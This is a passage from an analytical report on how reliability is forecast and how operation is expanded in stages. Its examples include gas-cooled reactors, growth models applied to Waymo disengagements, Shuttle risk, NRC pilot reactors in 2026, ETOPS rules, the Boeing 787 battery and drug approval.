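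Those doses are good evidence about routine work, but they do not measure the chance of a serious accident. Longoni and colleagues accept that it is difficult to draw a firm conclusion about operational safety from so few reactors and years. By 2015 the seven reactors they reviewed had about 90 calendar years between them, including long shutdowns. Even with no serious accidents in that time, the zero-failure bound would support only a claim of less than one every 30 reactor-years. The physics supports their case better than the operating record does, because the graphite absorbs a great deal of heat and the fuel normally runs far below the temperature at which it fails.

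A more worrying event occurred at Fort St. Vrain on 22 June 1984, when moisture entered the reactor and the operators cut the power to 30 percent. Moisture speeds up the chain reaction in this design, and the power rose again to 40 percent. Soon after midnight, high pressure in the vessel triggered an automatic shutdown, and six of the 37 pairs of control rods failed to drop in. Engineers traced the failure to corrosion of the rod drives. A test that November revealed that the reserve shutdown system had also failed, and moisture was again a likely cause.

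The leak could therefore raise the reactor's power and damage both systems meant to shut it down, which made this a common-cause failure. Copinger and Moses call the rod failure "a significant safety hazard". They also found that the plant's accident analysis had covered large leaks, but that nobody had properly understood the effect of small leaks over a long time.

Only 29 of the 279 catalogued events involved moisture or the instruments that detect it, and most of the others were considered routine. A simple count of events would have hidden that moisture did the most damage to both output and safety.

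Englert, Frieß and Ramana (2017), in *Accident Scenarios Involving Pebble Bed High Temperature Reactors*, question the claim that severe releases are impossible. They argue that fuel can fail even in normal operation, leaving radioactive material in the reactor that an accident could release. The AVR findings make their argument plausible. The plants' defenders are right that no accident at them harmed the public, but the plants' record is short.

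### Why the pairs cannot give a rate

Three gas-cooled pairs are too few for a statistical estimate. Even if larger plants were equally likely to do better or worse than their prototypes, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three did worse. Without a figure for HTR-10, it is also uncertain whether the larger Chinese plant did better or worse than its prototype.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Historians write about Fort St. Vrain and Superphénix because they disappointed people. Governments are more likely to pay for a successor when a prototype has done well. Some of that success may be luck, so selection alone would tend to make the successor look worse than the prototype, as in the military tests.

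Size, design and operator also changed together in every gas-cooled pair. The details of each fault can partly separate these causes. Water-lubricated bearings could have leaked in a small plant too, while the movement of tall columns of blocks depended on the core's layout and probably on its size. These details help explain particular failures, but they do not show how much a typical increase in size will reduce output.

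China's next plant could make it easier to separate the causes. According to Modern Power Systems, the planned HTR-PM600 would have six reactors driving one 650 MW turbine. If its designers keep the HTR-PM reactor design, the plant will be larger mainly because it has more reactors. HTR-PM's record would then be a fairly direct guide to how each reactor performs, but a much weaker guide to how six of them work together or to a fault that they all share.

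## Whether early learning-phase data forecast later reliability

If buyers and regulators could project early trends, such as the rise in HTR-PM's output from 2024 to 2025, buyers might accept a plant with a poor first year, and regulators might accept a prototype whose failures are still frequent but declining. Engineers have tried to project such trends since the 1960s, mostly with one simple curve.

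### The growth curve

In 1964 the American engineer J. T. Duane plotted the failures of several kinds of equipment against operating time on logarithmic scales and found that the points lay close to straight lines. His data came from electrical power and aircraft systems, whose early failure rates were up to 12 times their mature rates (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*). In later Army data on helicopters, missiles, navigation systems and ground radar, early rates were up to six times the mature rates.

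A straight line on logarithmic scales corresponds to the formula

N(t) = a × t^b

where N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, a sets the scale and b sets the trend. If b is 1, the failure rate is constant. If b is below 1, failures become rarer as engineers find and correct faults. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, a × b × t^(b−1), and its reciprocal is the current mean time between failures:

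current mean time between failures = t ÷ (b × N(t))

Suppose a prototype has failed 20 times in 1,000 hours and b is 0.6. The average gap between failures so far is 50 hours, but the system has improved, so its current mean time between failures is 1,000 ÷ (0.6 × 20), or about 83 hours. Under the formula, this figure grows in proportion to t^(1−b). At 10,000 hours of operation, it would be larger by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, reaching about 209 hours.

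Larry Crow, of the Army's systems analysis agency (AMSAA), turned Duane's line into a statistical model. The Crow-AMSAA model treats failures as random events whose average rate follows the curve, so an analyst can estimate b from the times t₁, t₂ and so on at which n failures occurred in a test of length T:

b = n ÷ [ln(T ÷ t₁) + ln(T ÷ t₂) + … + ln(T ÷ tₙ)]

Early failures add large logarithms to the sum, so a record with most of its failures near the start gives a low b.

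The model's forecast is also uncertain. With only 20 failures, an estimate of 0.6 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.89. The forecast for 10,000 hours would be about 590 hours at the low end of that interval and 72 hours at the high end, which is less than the 83 hours the analyst thought the system had already reached.

### What breaks the forecast

Even a perfect estimate of b is useful only if the trend continues, which requires engineers to keep correcting the faults that operation exposes. If they stop at 1,000 hours, because the budget runs out or the design is frozen for sale, the mean time between failures stays at 83 hours. The owner should then expect about 108 failures in the next 9,000 hours, rather than the 60 that the curve predicts.

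A redesign can introduce new faults. If one of these causes a failure every 100 hours on average and remains uncorrected at 10,000 hours, the mean time between failures is 68 hours, which is a third of the forecast and shorter than before the 9,000 hours of further work.

A change in operating conditions can make the forecast just as inaccurate. If customers use the equipment in a way that doubles its failure rate, they will get about 105 hours instead of the forecast 209. Untested conditions can also cause kinds of failure that the curve didn't include, as happened with the Army vehicle with the turret. For many of the 44 Army systems that the National Research Council panel compared, a curve fitted only to development data would have overestimated reliability from the start. The panel's call to check models against field results applies to growth curves too.

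The formula also sets no upper limit on reliability. In the example, the curve would eventually reach a mean time between failures of a million hours, after nearly two billion years of testing and correction. Nobody would rely on that figure, and the trend can't be used to tell where between 10,000 hours and two billion years of testing it stops being believable.

### Growth models and Waymo's disengagements

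Automated vehicles are a hard test for reliability growth models because developers keep changing the software. California requires companies testing these vehicles to report each disengagement, when control passes from the software to the human driver. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied eight growth models, including Duane's, to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements.

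After each disengagement, every model predicted how many miles the fleet would drive before the next one, and the researchers compared these predictions with the actual distances. If a model is well calibrated, the actual distance should fall below its predicted 30th percentile 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentile.

Most of the models failed this check. The Goel-Okumoto model's forecasts were consistently too optimistic, and those of two others were too pessimistic. The Musa-Okumoto model did best. Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated each model, using the pattern of its past errors to correct its next prediction. This greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, though it made Musa-Okumoto slightly worse. By the end, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

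That is a moderate success over a very short range. The models predicted one event ahead, with fresh data after every event, and were not tested on forecasting the fleet's performance a year later. Even when the predicted median is correct, the distance to the next event is very uncertain. If disengagements occur at random at a constant rate and the median distance between them is 7,500 miles, nine out of ten distances will be between about 550 and 32,000 miles.

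The data also made the test easier than it looks. Waymo reported monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random points within each month and repeated this to check whether the placement affected the results. The observed data were therefore 51 monthly totals, and most of the 528 gaps between disengagements were partly simulated.

Zhao and colleagues recommend growth models for planning tests but advise against using them to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough. Even if a model has predicted well in the past, its predictions will not reflect that the latest software update has made the vehicle much worse until the next failure occurs. The model that has predicted best so far may also become less accurate than others as more data arrive. Disengagements may fall partly because drivers trust the improved software and are slower to take over when they need to.

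### Learning at nuclear plants

Nuclear fleets have much longer records. Du and Parsons (2010), in *Capacity Factor Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed IAEA data from 1969 to 2010 on 428 water-cooled reactors, leaving out those below 300 MW because most were experimental or demonstration plants. The average capacity factor was 54 percent in the first year and rose to about 77 percent within a few years. The standard deviation across reactors fell from about 31 percentage points in the first year to about 20 later.

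A poor first year is therefore normal and a weak guide to the rest of a reactor's life. HTR-PM's 12 percent capacity factor in 2024 was low even for a first year, though it is a different type of reactor. One year's performance is a better guide to the next year's. Reactors with a high capacity factor tended to have a high one the following year, while those with a low one were harder to predict.

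Several groups of economists have tried to identify the source of the learning. *The effects of learning by doing on nuclear plant operating reliability* (Joskow and Rozanski, 1977; published in a journal in 1979) was an early study. According to Du and Parsons, it found that capacity factors rose significantly in the first years as operators gained experience, and that manufacturers also learned something as they built successive plants of the same design. Larger reactors had lower capacity factors. A later study by Geoffrey Rothwell attributed such differences to particular designs rather than to size in general.

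In *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, Lester and McCabe (1993) compared nuclear power in the United States and France. They found a learning effect in the first three years of a unit's operation, and further gains from experience with other units at the same site, of the same design, in the same company and across the industry. French plants benefited because their design was highly standardised and several units usually shared a site. American utilities bought several types of reactor and often built only one at a site, which Lester and McCabe concluded had substantially reduced their output.

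These results support a limited forecast. Most of the improvement that comes from a unit's own experience happens in its first three to five years. Later improvement depends on whether the owner can learn from similar units, which a one-off plant does not have. This pattern is not universal. Rothwell found the effects of age so mixed across manufacturers that he advised against using age to predict capacity factors. Krautmann and Solow found that performance no longer improved with age after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and that the performance of at least one design was declining.

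The largest change came much later and had little to do with the age of individual units. The American fleet's overall capacity factor was 58 percent in 1985. It later rose above 90 percent and has stayed there in recent years, according to Visualizing Energy's *What are capacity factors and why are they important?*. Part of the reason is that refuelling time fell from 104 days in 1990 to 40 in 2010. For a reactor that refuels every 18 months, saving 64 days adds about 12 percentage points to its capacity factor. From the late 1990s, owners also sold nearly half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, and a few large companies came to operate a growing share of them.

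The earlier data could not have predicted this rise. Du and Parsons fitted their model separately to the years before and after 2000. The long-run average for American reactors was 71 percent in the earlier period and 91 percent in the later one. For Japanese reactors it fell from 72 percent to 62 percent, even before the Fukushima accident of 2011. Forecasts based on the earlier averages, which were almost the same, would have been 20 percentage points too low for the United States and 10 too high for Japan.

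Roland Sturm found that in the early 1990s, reactor performance declined with age in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union after their political upheavals but improved with age in the West, even at reactors of identical design. Du and Parsons therefore doubt that investors should assume a 90 percent capacity factor for a new plant unless they have good reason to think that recent American practice will last and carry over to that plant.

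### First years of the EPR and the AP1000

The French-designed EPR and the American-designed AP1000 began operating in 2018, both in China. The designs drew on decades of experience with pressurised-water reactors, but early units of each still had long stoppages. At Sanmen, a faulty coolant pump kept the second AP1000 off line for most of 2019, its first full year of commercial operation. Taishan 1, the first EPR, entered commercial operation in December 2018 and ran until July 2021, when its operator shut it down because of damaged fuel rods. It restarted in August 2022.

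Taishan 1 is the harder case for forecasters because its long stoppage came near the end of the period in which a reactor's performance usually stabilizes. Two units are too few to establish an average for either design, but they show that a new reactor can lose a year of output because of a single component, which is consistent with the wide spread that Du and Parsons found.

### Learning about accidents

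Rising output does not show that accidents have become rarer. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate the American Reactor Safety Study predicted in the 1970s. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, but this is weak evidence of improvement, because with a constant accident rate at least two of the three would fall in that period about 18 percent of the time.

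NASA declared the Space Shuttle operational in 1982 after four successful test flights. Taken alone, four successes are compatible at 95 percent confidence with a loss rate as high as 53 percent. The Shuttle completed 24 flights before NASA lost Challenger and its crew on the 25th, in January 1986. By the same calculation, even those 24 successes were compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12 percent.

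Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a Florida Today report that managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it closer to 1 in 100. NASA's safety office later estimated the actual risk using a detailed model that drew on knowledge from both Shuttle accidents. The newspaper gave the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce the estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12.

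These estimates come from a model rather than from observed loss rates. If the risk of loss per flight had been 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, the programme would have had only about a 7 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or the estimates are somewhat high. Even if the estimates were halved, the early risk would still be thousands of times greater than managers believed.

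Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, reports that the risk also changed in steps rather than along a smooth curve, and did not improve appreciably during the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. Engineers had found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets on several flights before the Challenger accident, but a count of losses did not include this damage. The redesign after Challenger cut the estimated risk by about 40 percent.

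Later changes both raised and lowered the estimated risk. To comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the external fuel tank. More debris then struck the vehicle, and the estimated risk rose by about 80 percent. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia's wing. The Shuttle had flown 87 times in a row without a loss between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Projecting that record would have suggested steady improvement, while the model shows a large setback. Changes after Columbia cut the estimated risk by about 35 percent.

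Formal analysis at the time did not correct the error. A 1998 assessment put the chance of loss at 1 in 234. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown with the knowledge available before the 25th flight, and about three times what one would have shown before the 87th. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* describes the same bias in new rockets generally. Risk assessments usually represent a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed many of the early faults.

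### How far the trends carried

Uncrewed rockets fail often enough to show a trend. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of failure for the Soviet Molniya/Soyuz family and the American Atlas and Delta rockets halved about every 40 flights in the early period, as engineers found and corrected the causes of each failure. They fitted the same curve to the Shuttle, but it fits the early flights poorly. It implies that the risk had fallen by over a third by the 25th flight, whereas Hamlin found no appreciable improvement by then.

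Experience also carried over between designs when engineers kept most of the hardware. Thor, an American rocket, failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. Delta's designers started from Thor and replaced its unreliable parts, and Delta largely avoided the extra early failures that other new rockets suffered.

The early halving of failure risk did not continue. Extending the early curve for Molniya/Soyuz to the 500th flight gives a risk of about one failure in 11,000 launches, whereas the separate curve that Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the remaining risks gives about one in 21. A forecaster who followed the early trend that far would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 500, even though the trend was real and engineers were still correcting faults.

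Where failures were frequent and corrections continued, early trends predicted reliability only a short way ahead: to the next disengagement for Waymo, through the first three to five years for a typical reactor, and for perhaps the first hundred flights for a rocket. They did not predict the American fleet's later rise, Japan's decline or the Shuttle's accidents. Such short-range forecasts can still help a regulator who lets a technology expand in small steps, because each forecast has to hold only until the next review.

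## How licensed industries expand operation in stages

A regulator who lets a technology expand in small stages must decide what evidence is needed for each stage, who judges that evidence, how to limit the harm if the judgement is wrong, and what would return operation to an earlier stage. Nuclear, aviation and medicines regulators have all addressed these questions in their rules. We can learn from the rules how institutions protect themselves against weak predictions, but not how many accidents the stages have prevented, because no comparable group of reactors, airliners or drugs skipped them.

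### Proving a new reactor's safety features

The main American rule for new reactor designs is section 50.43(e) of the nuclear regulations, in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*. It covers designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, or that use passive or other innovative means to stay safe. An applicant can meet the rule in two ways, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether it has done so.

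- Analysis and partial tests. The applicant shows, by any mix of analysis, tests and experience, that each safety feature works and that the features do not interfere with one another. There must also be enough data to check the computer models used in the safety case.
- A prototype plant. The applicant tests a complete prototype. The NRC may impose extra requirements on its site, safety features or operation, to protect the public and the staff if an accident happens during the tests.

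In both cases the evidence must cover normal operation, sudden changes and specified accidents. It must also cover "equilibrium core conditions", which a core reaches after several refuellings, when its mix of fresh and used fuel stays about the same from one cycle to the next. A newly started reactor contains only fresh fuel, so a short test cannot supply this evidence by itself.

The rule does not require a prototype. Westinghouse got approval for the AP1000 with analysis and tests on scaled-down rigs, including an electrically heated model at Oregon State University, and the first complete AP1000 was a commercial plant. The rule also covers only safety, so it would not have prevented the coolant pump fault that made the second Sanmen unit lose most of a year's output.

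### Raising power in steps

Even with an operating licence, a new nuclear plant must reach full power in stages. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.68 describes the usual start-up programme for water-cooled reactors.

1. Staff test pumps, valves and controls before any fuel is in the reactor.
2. They load the fuel and make further checks, such as how fast the control rods drop.
3. They bring the reactor to criticality and measure its physics at very low power, usually below 5 percent.
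4. They raise the power in stages, with plateaus at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent.

At each plateau, engineers compare temperatures, coolant flow and the distribution of power in the core with their predictions. They also deliberately cause disturbances, such as by disconnecting the generator from the grid. Between plateaus are hold points, where staff may not raise the power until someone with authority has reviewed the results. Plant managers usually decide whether to proceed, while NRC inspectors observe and can intervene. If a measurement falls outside its limits, staff hold or lower the power until they resolve the problem.

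Low power limits the possible harm because a reactor core that has run briefly at a few percent of its rating contains little radioactive material and gives off little heat after shutdown. The early stages are weak evidence about accidents at full power because the conditions that would make an accident serious do not exist yet.

The start-up programme catches faults. At Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the first AP1000 in the United States, staff found a vibrating pipe in the cooling system and corrected it before the reactor first went critical in March 2023. Running Fort St. Vrain at part power also exposed the temperature fluctuations in its core. But a start-up programme usually lasts months, and some of the corrosion and dust in the older gas-cooled reactors took years to build up. Once a plant is in service, operators must shut it down under its licence if certain safety equipment stays out of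 order for too long, and the NRC can order a lower power limit.

### What the pilot reactors had achieved by late 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed executive orders intended to speed up these stages. According to POWER's *Deployable Energy's Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL* (2026), Executive Order 14301 directed the Department of Energy to set up a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories. The department would authorise these reactors itself, aiming for at least three to reach criticality by 4 July 2026. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to create a faster route to a commercial licence for designs that the Energy or Defense Departments had already tested.

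The Energy Department chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025, and the companies agreed to pay for their own tests. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists five gates for a private developer: a partnership agreement, an agreement on the safety design, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis and a readiness review. A Russian-language news item, *В США готовят к запуску портативный ядерный реактор Kaleidos* (2026), describes the readiness review of a transportable reactor built by Radiant. Department staff spent more than three weeks inspecting equipment, documents and safety instructions, and tested the operators in simulated emergencies.

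Seven new small reactors had gone critical by late November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. Five came through the department's pilot programmes, and two were experiments at a federal research centre in Nevada.

| Reactor and developer | First criticality in 2026 | Reported achievement | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore, Los Alamos | April–May | Criticality experiment | None reported |
| Mark-0, Antares | 4 June | Zero-power test; since taken apart | Mark-1, to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027 |
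| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | 18 June | Electricity for one computer chip | Commercial reactors from 2028 |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | 30 June | Zero-power test | None reported |
| Critical Test Reactor, Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Zero-power test of a full-scale core | A reactor producing 10 MW of electricity in 2027 |
| Groves-1, Oklo | 5 August | Clearance for unrestricted operation in November | Research, testing and training |
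| eVinci test reactor, Westinghouse | 24 August | Criticality at one-fifth scale, later repeated at 663 °C | None reported |

In a zero-power test, the chain reaction sustains itself but the core gives off almost no heat. The test checks calculations of how much fuel the core needs and how strongly the control rods affect it. It gives no evidence on whether the coolant can remove the heat of full power, whether hot fuel retains its radioactive products, or how long the machinery lasts. *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026) quotes John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, calling the Mark-0 result "proof that the system works". That claim is too broad, although Wagner also pointed out that Mark-0 had neither generated electricity nor run at full power.

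Aalo's test is more useful than its power level suggests because the core was full size, so the physics should carry over to the commercial reactor. The company also claimed, in Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says*, that criticality had validated its control systems, fuelling procedures and supply chain at commercial scale. The most difficult equipment will be tested later. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) lists sodium system tests, full-power operation and electricity production as later stages of the programme.

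Staged approval also continues after a reactor first goes critical. The Energy Department cleared the final hold point for Groves-1 three months after first criticality, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). In October, the department approved the final safety analysis for Last Energy's pilot plant in Texas, which uses the full-scale core of a 20 MW commercial design. World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026) reports that only the readiness review then remained before start-up.

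Radiant's reactor, Kaleidos, could provide the first substantial evidence at full power. Its five-phase programme includes at least 150 consecutive hours at full power without operator intervention, and ends once the reactor has produced as much energy as it would in 60 days at full power. If it ran for 60 days without an unplanned shutdown, the zero-failure bound would support a claim of fewer than one such shutdown every 20 days. That would be useful to an engineer but far from proof of commercial reliability. The reactor's power in the test is also unclear. The Russian report gives the target as 1 MW of heat, while the NRC describes Kaleidos as producing 1 MW of electricity, which would need roughly three times as much heat.

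Some developers are planning large fleets before such results exist. NPR's *A startup wants to build a massive nuclear-powered data center* (2026) reports that Valar, whose reactor had powered a single chip in July, proposes to put 456 reactors on federal land in Utah. The first would start in 2028, and the company could complete the site by 2032. Valar would install the reactors one at a time, which could let it correct faults in later units, but to meet the schedule it would have to install about two a week. If a fault took a year to appear, about a hundred reactors would already have it. The owners of Fort St. Vrain and THTR also committed to building before their prototypes had long operating records, but each was building only one plant.

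### What the regulator accepts from them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's October 2026 final rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, adds section 50.43(f). An applicant for a commercial licence may cite an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the Department of War (the Defense Department) to show that a design can perform its safety functions. The applicant must identify which NRC requirements the earlier work satisfies. If the design, its functions, its hazards, the site or the safety assumptions have changed, the applicant must show that the changed version also meets the requirements.

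Developers could use the rule from 25 November 2026. Voluntary guidance on how to apply took effect two days earlier, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, aims to finish reviewing a first-of-a-kind reactor in about 18 months and a repeat in 12 months. The NRC took almost 42 months to review an earlier small reactor design from the company NuScale.

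Because paragraph (e) remains in force, a short test can replace only part of the evidence. A developer can cite a zero-power result for the physics of the core, but still needs data on accidents, sudden changes and a core containing used fuel. The rule helps most when the pilot reactor closely resembles the commercial one and has run at power for a long time. None of the seven reactors had done that by late November.

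### The dispute over relying on the pilots

The NRC received 136 comments on its proposal, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Supporters included the reactor developers Valar and Deep Fission and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that they described traditional licensing as slow and expensive. Their position makes some sense, because if one group of federal engineers has checked a calculation properly, a second group could spend its time on what is new.

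Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* makes a broader case for the pilot programme. It acknowledges that the pilot reactors are not commercial, but argues that many earlier nuclear projects went almost directly from design to full-scale plant, so unresolved problems appeared when they were most expensive to fix. Test reactors let developers find some of these problems sooner. RAND's study of process plants only partly supports this argument, because its equation counted experience in commercial plants but not pilot results.

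Opponents of the proposal included the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Oregon Department of Energy and New York's energy research authority. Critics feared that the NRC would lose its role as an independent civilian check, especially where military data are classified. They also pointed out that the other departments may accept different levels of risk and different methods of containing radioactivity. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and it added a subsection confirming that applicants must meet the same safety standards as before.

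The value of that promise depends on who does the reviews. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The Vanguard USA also reports that in November the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews safety questions.

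The first review also took place under pressure, because the president had given the Energy Department a target number of reactors and a deadline. NPR reports that the department quietly overhauled its internal safety and security rules for reactors, and that Ward 250 then received rapid approval. The target gave the department a reason to be generous when judging readiness, though this does not show that it was.

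The most serious objection is that Executive Order 14300 could let an error in the Energy Department's analysis pass through both reviews. The order tells the NRC to concentrate on new risks and not to revisit those that the other departments have addressed. If NRC staff follow it closely, they could miss the errors that a second review is meant to catch. The independent review promised in the final rule would lower this risk, but it would also reduce the time saved.

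### Test flights before an airliner enters service

An aircraft manufacturer must also operate a new design for a while before selling it for ordinary use. Section 21.35 of the American aviation regulations requires flights of most new types to determine whether there is reasonable assurance that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly. These function and reliability flights last at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine not previously used in a certified aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decides whether to certify the design. Until the FAA certifies it, the aircraft carries no paying passengers, and the manufacturer must correct any serious defect and do more testing.

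By the zero-failure bound, 300 flight hours without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure per 100 hours. The flights can expose a door that jams or a pump that keeps overheating. The FAA relies on analysis and tests of individual systems to show that an aircraft meets the far stricter target for catastrophic failures.

### Long flights over water on two engines

American rules normally require a twin-engine airliner to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. The FAA can extend this limit to 120 minutes, 180 minutes or more under rules called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations. It approves the combination of aircraft and engine separately from the airline.

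The older way to gain approval relies on accumulated service. Airlines around the world must normally have run the aircraft and engine combination for a total of at least 250,000 engine-hours while staying within the shorter limit. The manufacturer must then show that the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns is no higher than the permitted maximum, which falls as the distance from an airport grows.

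| Maximum diversion time | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours allowed for approval | Later rate above which an airline must investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

(The investigation limits differ slightly for some North Pacific routes.)

Engine shutdowns are a good measure because they are rare, significant events that still happen often enough to count. At 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet would have about five in 250,000 engine-hours. The accident regulators fear, the loss of both engines, is far too rare to measure this way, so they have to infer its probability from the shutdown rate. On a seven-hour flight, the chance that either engine shuts down is 14 × 0.00002, or 0.00028. The chance that the other then shuts down during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. Multiplying the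 two gives about one double failure in 60 million flights.

This calculation is valid only if the engines fail independently. In 1983 mechanics left the oil seals off a part in all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three lost their oil on the same flight. The crew restarted one engine and landed in Miami. ETOPS rules therefore limit when the same mechanic can do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit. When shutdowns exceed the limits in the last column, the airline must look for common causes and systematic errors.

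The FAA can also move an aircraft back a stage. In April 2018 it cut the maximum diversion time for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from as much as 330 minutes to 140. Vibration could crack the compressor blades in these engines, and a long flight at high thrust could make the vibration worse. If one engine failed, the other would have to run at higher thrust, which would make it more likely to fail too. Counting single shutdowns in normal flight would not have revealed this risk.

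The newer route lets a manufacturer get approval before the aircraft enters service. Engineers must show how the design avoids the causes of engine shutdowns in earlier aircraft. They run the engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, including long diversions at high thrust, and fly the complete aircraft on realistic missions with failures and diversions. After service begins, the manufacturer must track and fix problems through at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. Boeing's 777 was the first airliner to take this route. The FAA approved it in May 1995, shortly before its first commercial flight, for flights up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport.

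Early approval relies on knowledge of why similar engines failed instead of on service hours. This substitution is much better justified for an airliner than for a reactor with no similar design in service, because engineers can study decades of recorded jet engine failures. Comparing the later records of aircraft approved early with those of aircraft approved after accumulating service hours would not show which route is safer, because manufacturers choose the route and newer aircraft also have better engines.

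### The Boeing 787 battery

Each Boeing 787 carried two large lithium-ion batteries, a type with little history in airliners, and the FAA set special conditions for them in 2007. Boeing estimated that a cell would overheat and vent its contents less than once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later, a battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. By then the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours.

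Two such events occurred in 52,000 hours, or one per 26,000 hours, which is 385 times Boeing's estimate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about one in 74,000. Two events give only a rough measurement of the rate, but even the low end of the 95 percent confidence interval is more than 45 times the estimate.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire and traced much of the problem to an assumption in Boeing's safety assessment that a short circuit inside one cell would make only that cell vent, without a fire. The assumption rested mainly on a test in which engineers drove a nail into a cell of an early version of the battery. Nobody had shown that the final battery would behave the same way when installed in the aircraft and under the worst conditions. In Boston, the heat spread from cell to cell. The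 investigators also found that neither Boeing's reviewers nor the FAA had noticed the gap.

More flight testing would probably not have revealed the fault. At a rate of one event in 26,000 hours, a 5,000-hour test programme has an 83 percent chance of passing without one. A better test would have been to short-circuit one cell of an installed battery and check whether the neighbouring cells overheated. That test takes one battery and an afternoon, but someone first has to recognise that the safety case depends on the result.

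The FAA grounded the American 787s on 16 January 2013, and other countries grounded theirs. Flights resumed that spring after Boeing added insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft. Investigators had not established what caused the short circuits, so the new design was meant to work even if one happened again. In January 2014 a cell vented in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Tokyo, and the damage stayed inside the box.

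### Medicines

New drugs are tested on more people at each stage, from perhaps a few dozen volunteers in the first phase to up to several hundred patients in the second and up to several thousand in the third. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plans, can halt a trial if participants face unreasonable risk, and decides whether to approve the drug. Even if none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular side effect, the trial supports only the claim that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, so the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval and can add warnings or seek a drug's withdrawal. Downing and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017 that, of 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 71 (32 percent) later had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind, or a public safety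 notice. Only three drugs were withdrawn, and the typical first event came about four years after approval. Safety events were more common among drugs the FDA had approved by its accelerated route or close to a review deadline, though those drugs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

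## What expanding fleets of automated vehicles show

Automated driving is one of the few uses of AI that companies have taken from supervised testing to public service under government permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a human safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service and lets companies carry passengers without a driver, first in a free pilot program and later for fares. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

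The permits required less evidence than the aviation rules for long flights by twin-engine aircraft, which specify a maximum rate of engine shutdowns. California's original rules set no maximum crash rate or minimum mileage. A company had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe.

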